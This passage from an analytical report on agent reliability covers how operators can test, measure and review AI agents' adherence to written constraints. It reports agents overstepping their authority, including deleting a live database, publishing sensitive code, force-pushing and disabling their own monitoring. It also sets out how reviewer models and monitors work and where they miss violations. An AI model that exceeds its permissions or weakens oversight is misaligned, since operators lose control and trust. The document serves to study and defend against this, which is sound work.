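| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

The 63% recurs because an agent that fails on average once in *n* tasks has a chance of about 1/*e*, or 37%, of completing *n* tasks without failing. At a rate of one violation in a thousand tasks, at least one violation in a thousand tasks is therefore more likely than not, though people who hear that rate may think a thousand tasks are safe.

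A rate therefore means little without its unit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli apply the same formula to aircraft software that processes ten inputs a second, or 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure during the flight below one in a billion, the software must fail on fewer than about three inputs in a million billion.

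Agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that does 5,000 tasks a year, with fifty tool calls per task, makes 250,000 calls. Even a violation rate of one in a million calls gives a 22% chance of at least one violation that year.

### What a clean test can show

Operators usually learn about an agent from a pilot in which nothing goes wrong. The formula for accumulation, turned round, gives the value of that evidence. An agent with violation rate *q* gets through *n* independent runs cleanly with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

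*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical researchers for trials of more than thirty patients in which nobody had a particular side effect. The result, 3/*n*, is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

An operator therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to support the claim that an agent's violation rate is at most 0.1%. A pilot of 100 tasks without a violation supports only a limit of 3%. An agent that breaks the constraint in 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of passing that pilot. If it passes, it will more likely than not commit its first violation within the next 69 tasks.

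Shorter trials show even less. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent take a type of action unattended after ten clean approvals in a row. Ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%. The paper also notes that in any supervised pilot where a person reviews each action and rejects the bad ones, the actions that go through are evidence about the reviewer as much as the agent. Because the agent will then act without the reviewer, the operator has to count everything it attempted, including the rejected actions.

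Sample size also limits professional safety tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public sets of prompts that researchers use to check whether models produce harmful output. Seven are large enough to detect a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, which takes 299 prompts, but none is large enough to detect a rate of 0.1%. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would get through all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT without a failure 73% of the time. Even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, can detect only failure rates of about 0.14% or higher with the same confidence.

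These figures assume no violations. With one violation, the operator needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to support the same 0.1%, and with two, about 6,300. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software agents trained by trial and error, finds that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the acceptable one. It recommends testing in stages and continuing only while a pass remains feasible. This saves money, but the operator should fix the stages in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the results look good will pass too many bad agents.

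Littlewood and Strigini put the question in a way that is closer to what an operator wants to know, which is how long the good behaviour will last. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failure. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is then

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

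When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half, so a program that has worked for a month has an even chance of working for another month. If we count tasks instead of hours, an operator who has seen 100 clean tasks and plans to run 5,000 over the next year has about a 2% chance of seeing no violations that year.

Operators usually know something beforehand, for instance from the developer's own tests, so 2% may be too pessimistic. But the formula shows how little of their confidence comes from the pilot. In one of the paper's examples, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To end up that confident, the observer must have been essentially that confident before the test began.

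For systems with the most demanding reliability requirements, testing alone takes too long to measure the failure rate. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

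An email agent is a much easier case because few operators need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and because testing can go much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that someone can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day in real use, and a test of one input takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to sixteen months. An operator whose agent does 5,000 tasks a year can run copies in parallel and get through a year's work in a day or so.

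In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini similarly conceded that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000, saying that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. But they warned that as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test environment and the program that marks the results are trustworthy.

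### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

Critics of the measurement view can accept this arithmetic and still doubt the measured rate used in it. Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks are short, with a violation rate of 0.2%, and 5% are long, with a violation rate of 16%. The average is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 1%. That is five times the rate for short tasks and one-sixteenth of the rate for long ones, which account for about four in five violations.

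The average can also change even if the agent stays the same. If the operator likes the results and gives the agent more long tasks, so that they make up 20% of the total, the violation rate rises to 3.4%. An operator who had tested only short tasks would have expected 0.2%.

Real systems vary in this way. Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, built a set of agents that fetch data from several providers, each with its own access conditions. The agents completed 89% of tasks over 600 runs, with success rates of up to 98% for requests in technical language but only 72% for casual, vague ones. These rates measure task success. The system broke no access policy in any run, which by the rule of three supports a violation rate of no more than 0.5%. That result applies to the whole system rather than to the model's obedience, because the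 providers' software checked each user's credentials independently of the agents.

Measuring each condition separately helps, but showing a failure rate of 0.1% for both short and long tasks takes 3,000 clean runs of each. A more serious problem is that the operator has to know which conditions matter. Yue had no reason to think that the size of the inbox would determine whether the agent retained her instruction, so she would not have thought to test for it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tests with reworded instructions and varied tasks would have revealed whether Replit's agent could keep to a ban on deleting the database. They might have, but only if one of the variations had included something like the empty query results that preceded the deletion.

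Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, because nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. For an agent, this means drawing test tasks at random from the operator's own records instead of making them up. A trial on a full copy of Yue's real inbox would probably have triggered the compaction, even if nobody had foreseen it. But even a random sample contains few examples of rare situations. If one task in 2,000 is the kind that leads to disaster, a test of 3,000 tasks should include only one or two.

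Measuring the adherence rate helps least when someone is trying to make the agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study. An attacker who can plant text in an email will look for wording that works and then use it every time, so an agent that rarely fails on ordinary emails may still fail often on the attacker's.

### Repeated runs and replaced models

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent, and test runs often are not. An operator who needs 3,000 runs may write 100 tasks and repeat each of them thirty times. If the agent tends to behave the same way whenever it meets the same task, most of the repeats add little. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by

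1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*,

where *k* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats of the same task. With thirty repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194 independent ones. A clean result then supports a rate of roughly 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

Repeats are still useful for finding out how the agent handles a particular task. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests under different random seeds and temperatures. For about 7.5% of requests, a single test gave a different verdict from the majority of twenty tests. Using three tests per request cut this to 5%. To estimate an overall adherence rate, however, an operator with a fixed budget generally learns more from new tasks than from repeats.

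Dependence between violations also matters after deployment. The expected loss, *n* × *q* × *L*, is correct whether or not violations are independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one violation assumes independence and usually gives too high a figure when violations cluster. Clustering also makes the bad years worse. If a change in the format of incoming invoices leads the agent to break its instruction, it may do so several hundred times before anyone notices. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a related danger for operators who use several agents as backups for each other. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that they all fail.

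A measured adherence rate also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Pan and colleagues write that a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow may invalidate earlier evidence, and that the operator must retest whatever the change affects. Any of these can change within weeks, and the company that supplies the model may make the change.

Rewriting the instruction after a violation counts as a change too. The operator who adds "this includes newsletters" to a rule has an agent with no test record, although it probably behaves much like the old one. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same difficulty with software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time without a failure. They also found that testing and repairing brings diminishing returns, because the faults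 that cause frequent failures are found first. In one command and control system, reaching an average of 289 units of running time between failures took 22 times that average in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 units took 70 times that average.

Supporters of measurement can reply that most of this work is automatic. Once an operator has a set of test tasks and a program to mark them, rerunning the tests after every change takes little besides computer time. This is true if the program marks reliably, which an operator cannot assume.

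### Errors in scoring

To compute an adherence rate, someone has to decide whether the agent broke the constraint in each run. Reading 3,000 transcripts is slow, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and list its use among the limitations of their study.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested the common complaint that AI judges are unstable. Four models judged 320 performance reviews and career statements written by AI, assessing each text ninety times against a list of rules. The verdicts were stable, with more than 99% agreement on average, but the reasons varied. For a rule that limited a review to 200 words, the most common justification appeared in only 19% of the repeats, because the judges often supported the same verdict with different, made-up word counts.

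Shergadwala measured the stability of verdicts, not their accuracy, so the study does not show how many were wrong. Repeating a judgment is a poor way for operators to check it, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time is as consistent as one that is right every time.

Small errors by a judge have a large effect when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a constraint in 0.1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. It will flag about 1.1% of all runs, eleven times the true rate, and only one flag in twelve will be correct. A test of 3,000 runs would produce about 33 flags, which a person can check by hand. Missed violations are harder to deal with because nothing draws attention to them. If the judge misses a fifth of them, 3,000 runs without a flag support a claim that the rate is below 0.125%, instead of below 0.1%. If nobody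 knows how many it misses, those runs don't support any particular limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers the same warning, that a report of zero side effects is only as reliable as the effort to detect them.

The best remedy is to let an ordinary program do the scoring wherever it can, as Shergadwala also recommends. A mail service's log shows whether a message disappeared before Yue approved it, so scoring that takes no judgment. In a second set of 600 runs, Grunewald and colleagues had a model verify the outcome of each request. The model reported falsely on about 1% of the unauthorised requests, and the researchers confirmed from the system's logs that no data had been extracted.

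However, this remedy weakens the case for relying on measurement. A program that can recognise a violation from the agent's request can usually block the request too, so the constraints that an operator can score most reliably are often ones the operator could have enforced. No program can enforce an instruction such as "archive only what is unimportant", so a judge or a person has to score the test. Measurement is most useful for instructions of this kind, where the measured rate is least certain, and for limits that a program could enforce if the operator's platform allowed it.

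### Turning a rate into a decision

Despite these problems, an operator can use the arithmetic to decide which constraints need only a written instruction and which need more. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers and documented evidence. The operator should therefore start by writing down what counts as a violation and what kinds of task the agent will do.

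The operator next has to estimate the damage one violation would do, including the expense of repairing it, and whether it could be repaired at all. The operator also has to count how many times a year the agent could break the constraint, which is often far fewer than the number of tasks. Test runs should be counted in the same way, because a run in which the agent had no opportunity to delete anything is no evidence that it would follow an instruction not to delete.

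If the operator can undo a violation, the limit can be a tolerable number of violations per year, *A*. The highest acceptable violation rate is then *A*/*n*, and by the rule of three, supporting that rate takes 3*n*/*A* runs without a violation. If nobody can undo the violation, the operator should instead choose an acceptable probability of at least one violation in the year and use that in place of *A*. The following examples assume that *n* is 5,000 occasions a year.

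| Violation | Cost | Can the operator undo it? | Acceptable limit | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing an invoice in the wrong folder | $50 | Yes | 50 a year | 1% | 300 |
| Sending a client an unapproved quotation | $2,000 | Partly | 1 a year | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Deleting the live database | $200,000 | No | 1% chance a year | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

In the first case, the operator can rely on the written instruction if a few hundred test runs go well. In the last case, no realistic test could justify relying on it. The quotation case is borderline. An operator with an automatic test could run 15,000 tasks, but it may be cheaper to hold each quotation for an hour before sending it, so that someone can cancel it.

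Because *n* is the operator's workload for a year, the formula gives a rule of thumb in years of work. The agent has to complete three years' worth of occasions without a violation to support a limit of one violation a year, and 300 years' worth to support a 1% chance of a violation in a year.

An operator who cannot run that many tests can instead reduce how often the agent has access. If the agent can access the live database only for twenty maintenance jobs a year, a 1% annual chance of losing the database corresponds to a rate of 0.05% per job. Showing that rate takes 6,000 test runs without a violation, which is demanding but possible. The permission that keeps the agent out between jobs is a form of external enforcement, so this approach combines enforcement with measurement.

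The operator should keep counting violations after the agent starts work. If the limit is one violation a year, an agent that just meets it has only a 0.3% chance of committing two in its first month. If that happens, most likely either the test was unrepresentative or something has changed since, and the operator should withdraw the agent's access until they have used a new test to find out which.

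## The view that a reviewer can catch what the instruction misses

Permissions and measurement both work poorly for an instruction such as "archive only what is unimportant". Supporters of review would still keep the instruction, because a language model can usually work out that a tax notice matters and an old newsletter doesn't. They accept that the agent will sometimes get this wrong, so they want someone to check the risky steps before the agent takes them.

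A sentence can convey what the operator is trying to achieve and cover situations that nobody listed in advance. The reviewer's job is also narrower than the agent's, since it only has to judge one proposed action at a time. And because the check comes before the action, it can work even when the damage would be too fast to interrupt, as at PocketOS. If the agent attempts a violation on a share *q* of occasions, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those attempts, the violation rate falls to

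*q* × (1 − *d*).

If an agent would overstep ten times in 5,000 tasks, a reviewer that catches 80% of those attempts would cut the number to two. The reviewer can be a person who approves each action or a second model. Another option, which requires less reviewing, is for the agent to stop and ask when it is unsure.

### Approval by a person

Yue's instruction described this arrangement, but nothing enforced it. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software waits for the user's approval before most commands and file edits. Compaction cannot remove that rule. The user also knows better than any model what they meant by the instruction.

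Reviewers tire of approving prompts and pay less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which most of the 1,053 paid testers let a dangerous command through. A reviewer also has to be at the keyboard, so an agent working overnight would spend most of the night waiting for approval.

### Agents that ask when they are unsure

An agent that asked only when necessary would take up much less of the operator's time, but it would have to recognise which actions need permission. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten models on this. Each of the 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, the user wants generated files cleared out of the Downloads folder. Moving a generated image to the trash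 is a reasonable way to do that, but the same instruction does not clearly authorise deleting it permanently.

Most scenarios come in matched pairs like this one. The scenarios in each of the 48 pairs differ in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result. Three computer science students labelled all the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149.

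The models chose the same response as the majority between 51% and 73% of the time. Depending on the model, they acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. Some of these differences are matters of opinion, since the students agreed unanimously on only 79 scenarios. More worryingly, features that ought to matter barely affected some models' choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the twelve pairs that tested this.

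Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks, with simulated tools and the option to ask the user at any point. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The comparison can't identify the cause because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, in the tasks the models had to come up with the action themselves, and the prompt didn't mention permission. But operators use agents in much the same way as the tasks did, so a model's cautious answer about a hypothetical deletion is weak evidence that it will ask before a real one.

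The models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them cases in which a written policy settled whether to ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. An operator should therefore name the actions that require a question, such as any permanent deletion, instead of telling the agent to ask when in doubt. The test cases were short and synthetic, though, and compaction can remove a rule about when to ask just as it can remove other written constraints. Some products also discourage questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification.

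### How Anthropic's auto mode reviews actions

When an agent decides for itself whether to ask before acting, the same model chooses the action and judges whether it needs approval. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives that judgement to a separate model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for this separation in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, which describes a similar system at OpenAI. They write that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. The reviewer isn't under that pressure because it has no task to finish.

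Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that first sorts out the actions that need no review. These include reading and searching files, and anything covered by a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them through version control. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without review.

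Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The reviewer's prompt contains a list of things to block, a list of exceptions and guidance on what counts as the user's consent. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes everything else the agent wrote. Otherwise the agent could argue that the user had implicitly approved an action, and the reviewer might allow it on that basis. The software also removes the results of tool calls, since an attacker could plant instructions in them. But without those results, if the agent cancels a job that the user never mentioned by number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic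 included the agent's prose and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage has it reason through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

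When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session instead.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

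| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, cutting wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions. But it also releases about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage flagged. An operator who cared only about safety would use the first stage alone, but might find it hard to work with an agent when one in twelve of its ordinary actions is wrongly blocked.

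The 17% is a rough figure, based on about nine of 52 actions. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This sample was also not random, because it included only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a reviewer to spot too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The agent then force-pushes, overwriting the existing history, and the reviewer accepts the request as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is awkward for supporters of review, because a permission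 can already detect a force-push, and the reason for adding a model was to judge whether the user wanted one.

### What the 17% replaces

A reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions can make an operator more or less safe, depending on what the operator was doing before. Claude Code has long had a setting that turns off permission prompts. If an agent attempts 100 overreaching actions with that setting on, all 100 run, whereas auto mode would let through about 17. A careful person who catches 95 would let through five, so replacing that person with auto mode would more than triple the number. Auto mode would be a large improvement on someone who approves prompts without reading them and catches only 20. Anthropic draws the same distinction and says that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

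Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10, roughly that of deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity Anthropic tested.

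The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that auto mode prevents more than half of serious harm. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The percentages could also understate auto mode's benefit, and Anthropic does not publish the counts needed to check.

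Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The grading model could have misjudged what users had asked for, which auto mode's reviewer also finds hard to judge. Anthropic, which sells the product, was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. A trial that assigned the mode at random and had people check the grades would be much stronger evidence.

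The reviewer has also changed since March. Anthropic has added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the reviewer now receives a list of the changes at risk. It also runs on a newer model by default. These updates probably help, but the 17% figure applies to the earlier version, and the current figure could be higher or lower.

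### When the agent and the reviewer fail together

Critics object that a model reading written rules is a safeguard that sometimes fails, whether it acts or reviews. Supporters can reply that two imperfect safeguards are much better than one. If an agent breaks a constraint on 1% of occasions and a reviewer misses 10% of violations, violations should get through on only 0.1% of occasions. But this figure holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to miss this agent's violations than any others.

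There is good reason to doubt this. Let *q* and *m* be the agent's violation rate and the reviewer's miss rate on a particular kind of occasion. Averaged over all occasions, the share of violations that get through is

mean(*q* × *m*) = mean(*q*) × mean(*m*) + cov(*q*, *m*).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the reviewer tends to make mistakes on the same occasions as the agent. In the following invented example, one request in ten is ambiguous.

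| Requests | Share of occasions | Agent attempts a violation | Reviewer misses it | Violation gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| All, assuming independence | 100% | 1.09% | 12.5% | 0.14% |
| All, in fact | 100% | 1.09% | 74% | 0.80% |

In a test that spread forbidden actions evenly over all requests, the reviewer would miss 12.5% of them. But this agent's violations come mostly from ambiguous requests, where the reviewer is weak, so the reviewer misses 74% of them. Almost six times as many violations get through as you would expect from multiplying the agent's violation rate by the reviewer's 12.5% miss rate.

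An operator can avoid this error by measuring the reviewer on the agent's own violations. Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that agents attempted, so it includes the effect of any weaknesses the two models shared in those cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, which may differ from the mistakes agents make in practice.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, provide the clearest evidence of shared failures. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with requests that often left the limits unstated. The products' reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions their own agents proposed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files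 without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had also found that auto mode missed far more on ambiguous requests than Anthropic's figure suggests.

These rates depend partly on how Yang and colleagues defined a miss. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so no reviewer could have known about those rules for certain. A careful person might have asked, but might also have guessed wrong. Still, the same gap in the request misled both the agent and the reviewer, so their errors were not independent.

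A stronger reviewer did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the same material to a more capable model from each vendor, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from ten of 24 to one for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

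Stating the limits worked much better. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request saying which files or jobs the agent could touch, for example only those belonging to the user. On the same recorded actions, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents did the tasks again with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences were designed to state the limits completely, and an operator's own wording may leave some out. Still, the experiment supports relying mainly on the instruction to keep agents in scope, and it suggests that an operator with an hour to spare should first use it to write clearer limits.

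Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions that it had recognised the user had not authorised. It rates authorisation and risk separately, and in one run it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. An operator who wants a limit to hold regardless of risk would have to instruct the reviewer to reject any action the user has not authorised.

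### Giving the reviewer different information

A reviewer is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake when it has information that the agent lacks. For example, if the agent's summary dropped Yue's proviso during a compaction, a reviewer that received her original messages would still have it. A reviewer that read only the same summary would be far less useful.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that shows the reviewer what a command does, because the command's text can be a poor guide. For instance, "make clean" runs whatever the project's build file lists under that name, which could delete temporary files or the entire source code. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, runs the command in the sandbox, and gives the reviewer a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. The changes stay if the reviewer approves;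 otherwise Caper restores the saved copy.

With Caper, 6.7% of 682 potentially harmful tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. The difference was larger on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool with harmful code hidden inside it. On those tasks, the harm rate was 7.8% with Caper and between 35.3% and 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, so it was not simply refusing more often.

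This method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. PocketOS lost its database through a call to another company's server, and nobody can try such a call and then undo it. Caper disables outside connections for this reason, so its report would show the attempt to connect but not what the call would have deleted.

Reviewers that look at one action at a time can also miss violations that build up over many actions, such as exceeding a limit of fifty messages a day. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows the whole session, looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint, and can pause the work and alert the user.

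If the agent can alter the reviewer, the review depends on the agent in another way. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The reviewer therefore needs the same protection from the agent as the approval list for Yue's deletions.

OpenAI's Codex combines the two kinds of safeguard. Its agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access, and it needs the reviewer's approval only to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved all but seven of the other 720. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge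 that the reviewer can interpret what the user wants but lacks the certainty of a traditional security rule, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. If too many harmless actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises operators to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve more.

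## How often written constraints hold, and what makes them fail

How much an operator needs a permission or a reviewer depends on how often the agent would break the instruction without one. Measurement can work as its supporters hope only if that rate is low, and stable enough for this month's test to predict next month's work. Several research groups measured the rate in 2026, and their results range from no violations to violations in more than half of runs. Most of that spread comes from differences in test conditions, so an operator using one of these figures has to know how the researchers got it.

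### AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present AuthorizationBench, the test with the widest range of everyday tasks. They built it from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what their users had asked for, and wrote each case up as a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would go beyond the instruction. In one contract, the user tells the agent to consult a forum for help with a compilation error, and posting there from the user's account would go beyond the instruction. In the recorded run, the agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it had already broken the contract by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply.

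The researchers varied the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation to expand the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. The agents worked with simulated services. They could always finish without overstepping, but nothing stopped them from overstepping. Four models did every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs a model's loop and gives it tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. A judge model checked each run for the forbidden actions, and agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs.

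The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was about the same, at 19.1%. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, the agents took it in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

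More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect differed by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. An operator who raises the effort setting to improve compliance may therefore reduce it.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task, but it is only an association. Agents may be more likely both to ask and to comply when the limit is easy to see. The simulated user also refused every out-of-bounds proposal, which a busy person might not do. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both consulted the user and overstepped, it asked its first question only after its first forbidden action.

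The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If each run had independently had the overall 19.2% chance of failure, that figure would have been about 47%, so the failures were concentrated in certain combinations. If the overall rate also holds for these 30 tasks, a combination that failed at all failed in about 2.4 of its three runs on average. An operator whose agent does the same job every day could therefore find most failures of this kind with a handful of trial runs, but this doesn't help with a job the agent has never done.

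### Why one in five is not a base rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That rate applies only to tasks like theirs, each of which is derived from a case in which an agent is known to have overstepped and contains a temptation, such as an interesting file next to the relevant one, or a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. If, to use an invented figure, one ordinary task in fifty contained such a temptation, and agents never exceeded their authority in the others, the rate in ordinary use would be about 0.4%. The benchmark provides no way to estimate the real proportion of ordinary tasks that contain one.

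The rate could also be too low for some uses. The judge checked only for the forbidden actions listed in the contract, so it did not count any other overreach. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the rate leaves out failures that occur later in long sessions.

The researchers also removed material from the AuthorizationBench tasks that would reveal the limit to the agent. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether an agent can work out an unstated limit, as when a user asks only for suggestions and the agent starts deleting. The 19.2% is not the rate at which agents break an explicit instruction such as "do not delete anything", which is the kind Yue gave.

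Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, gave coding agents harmless programming requests in 10,000 runs, and the agents did something unauthorised in 19.51% of them. The rates for individual pairs of agent and model ran from 4.8% to 57.2%. To find failures efficiently, the researchers' software kept a running estimate of how often each of 120 kinds of scenario led to overreach, and spent more runs on the kinds with the highest estimates. It also added small nudges towards overreach to the prompts or files. Both steps raise the rate by design, so the closeness of the overall rate to the AuthorizationBench figure is a coincidence.

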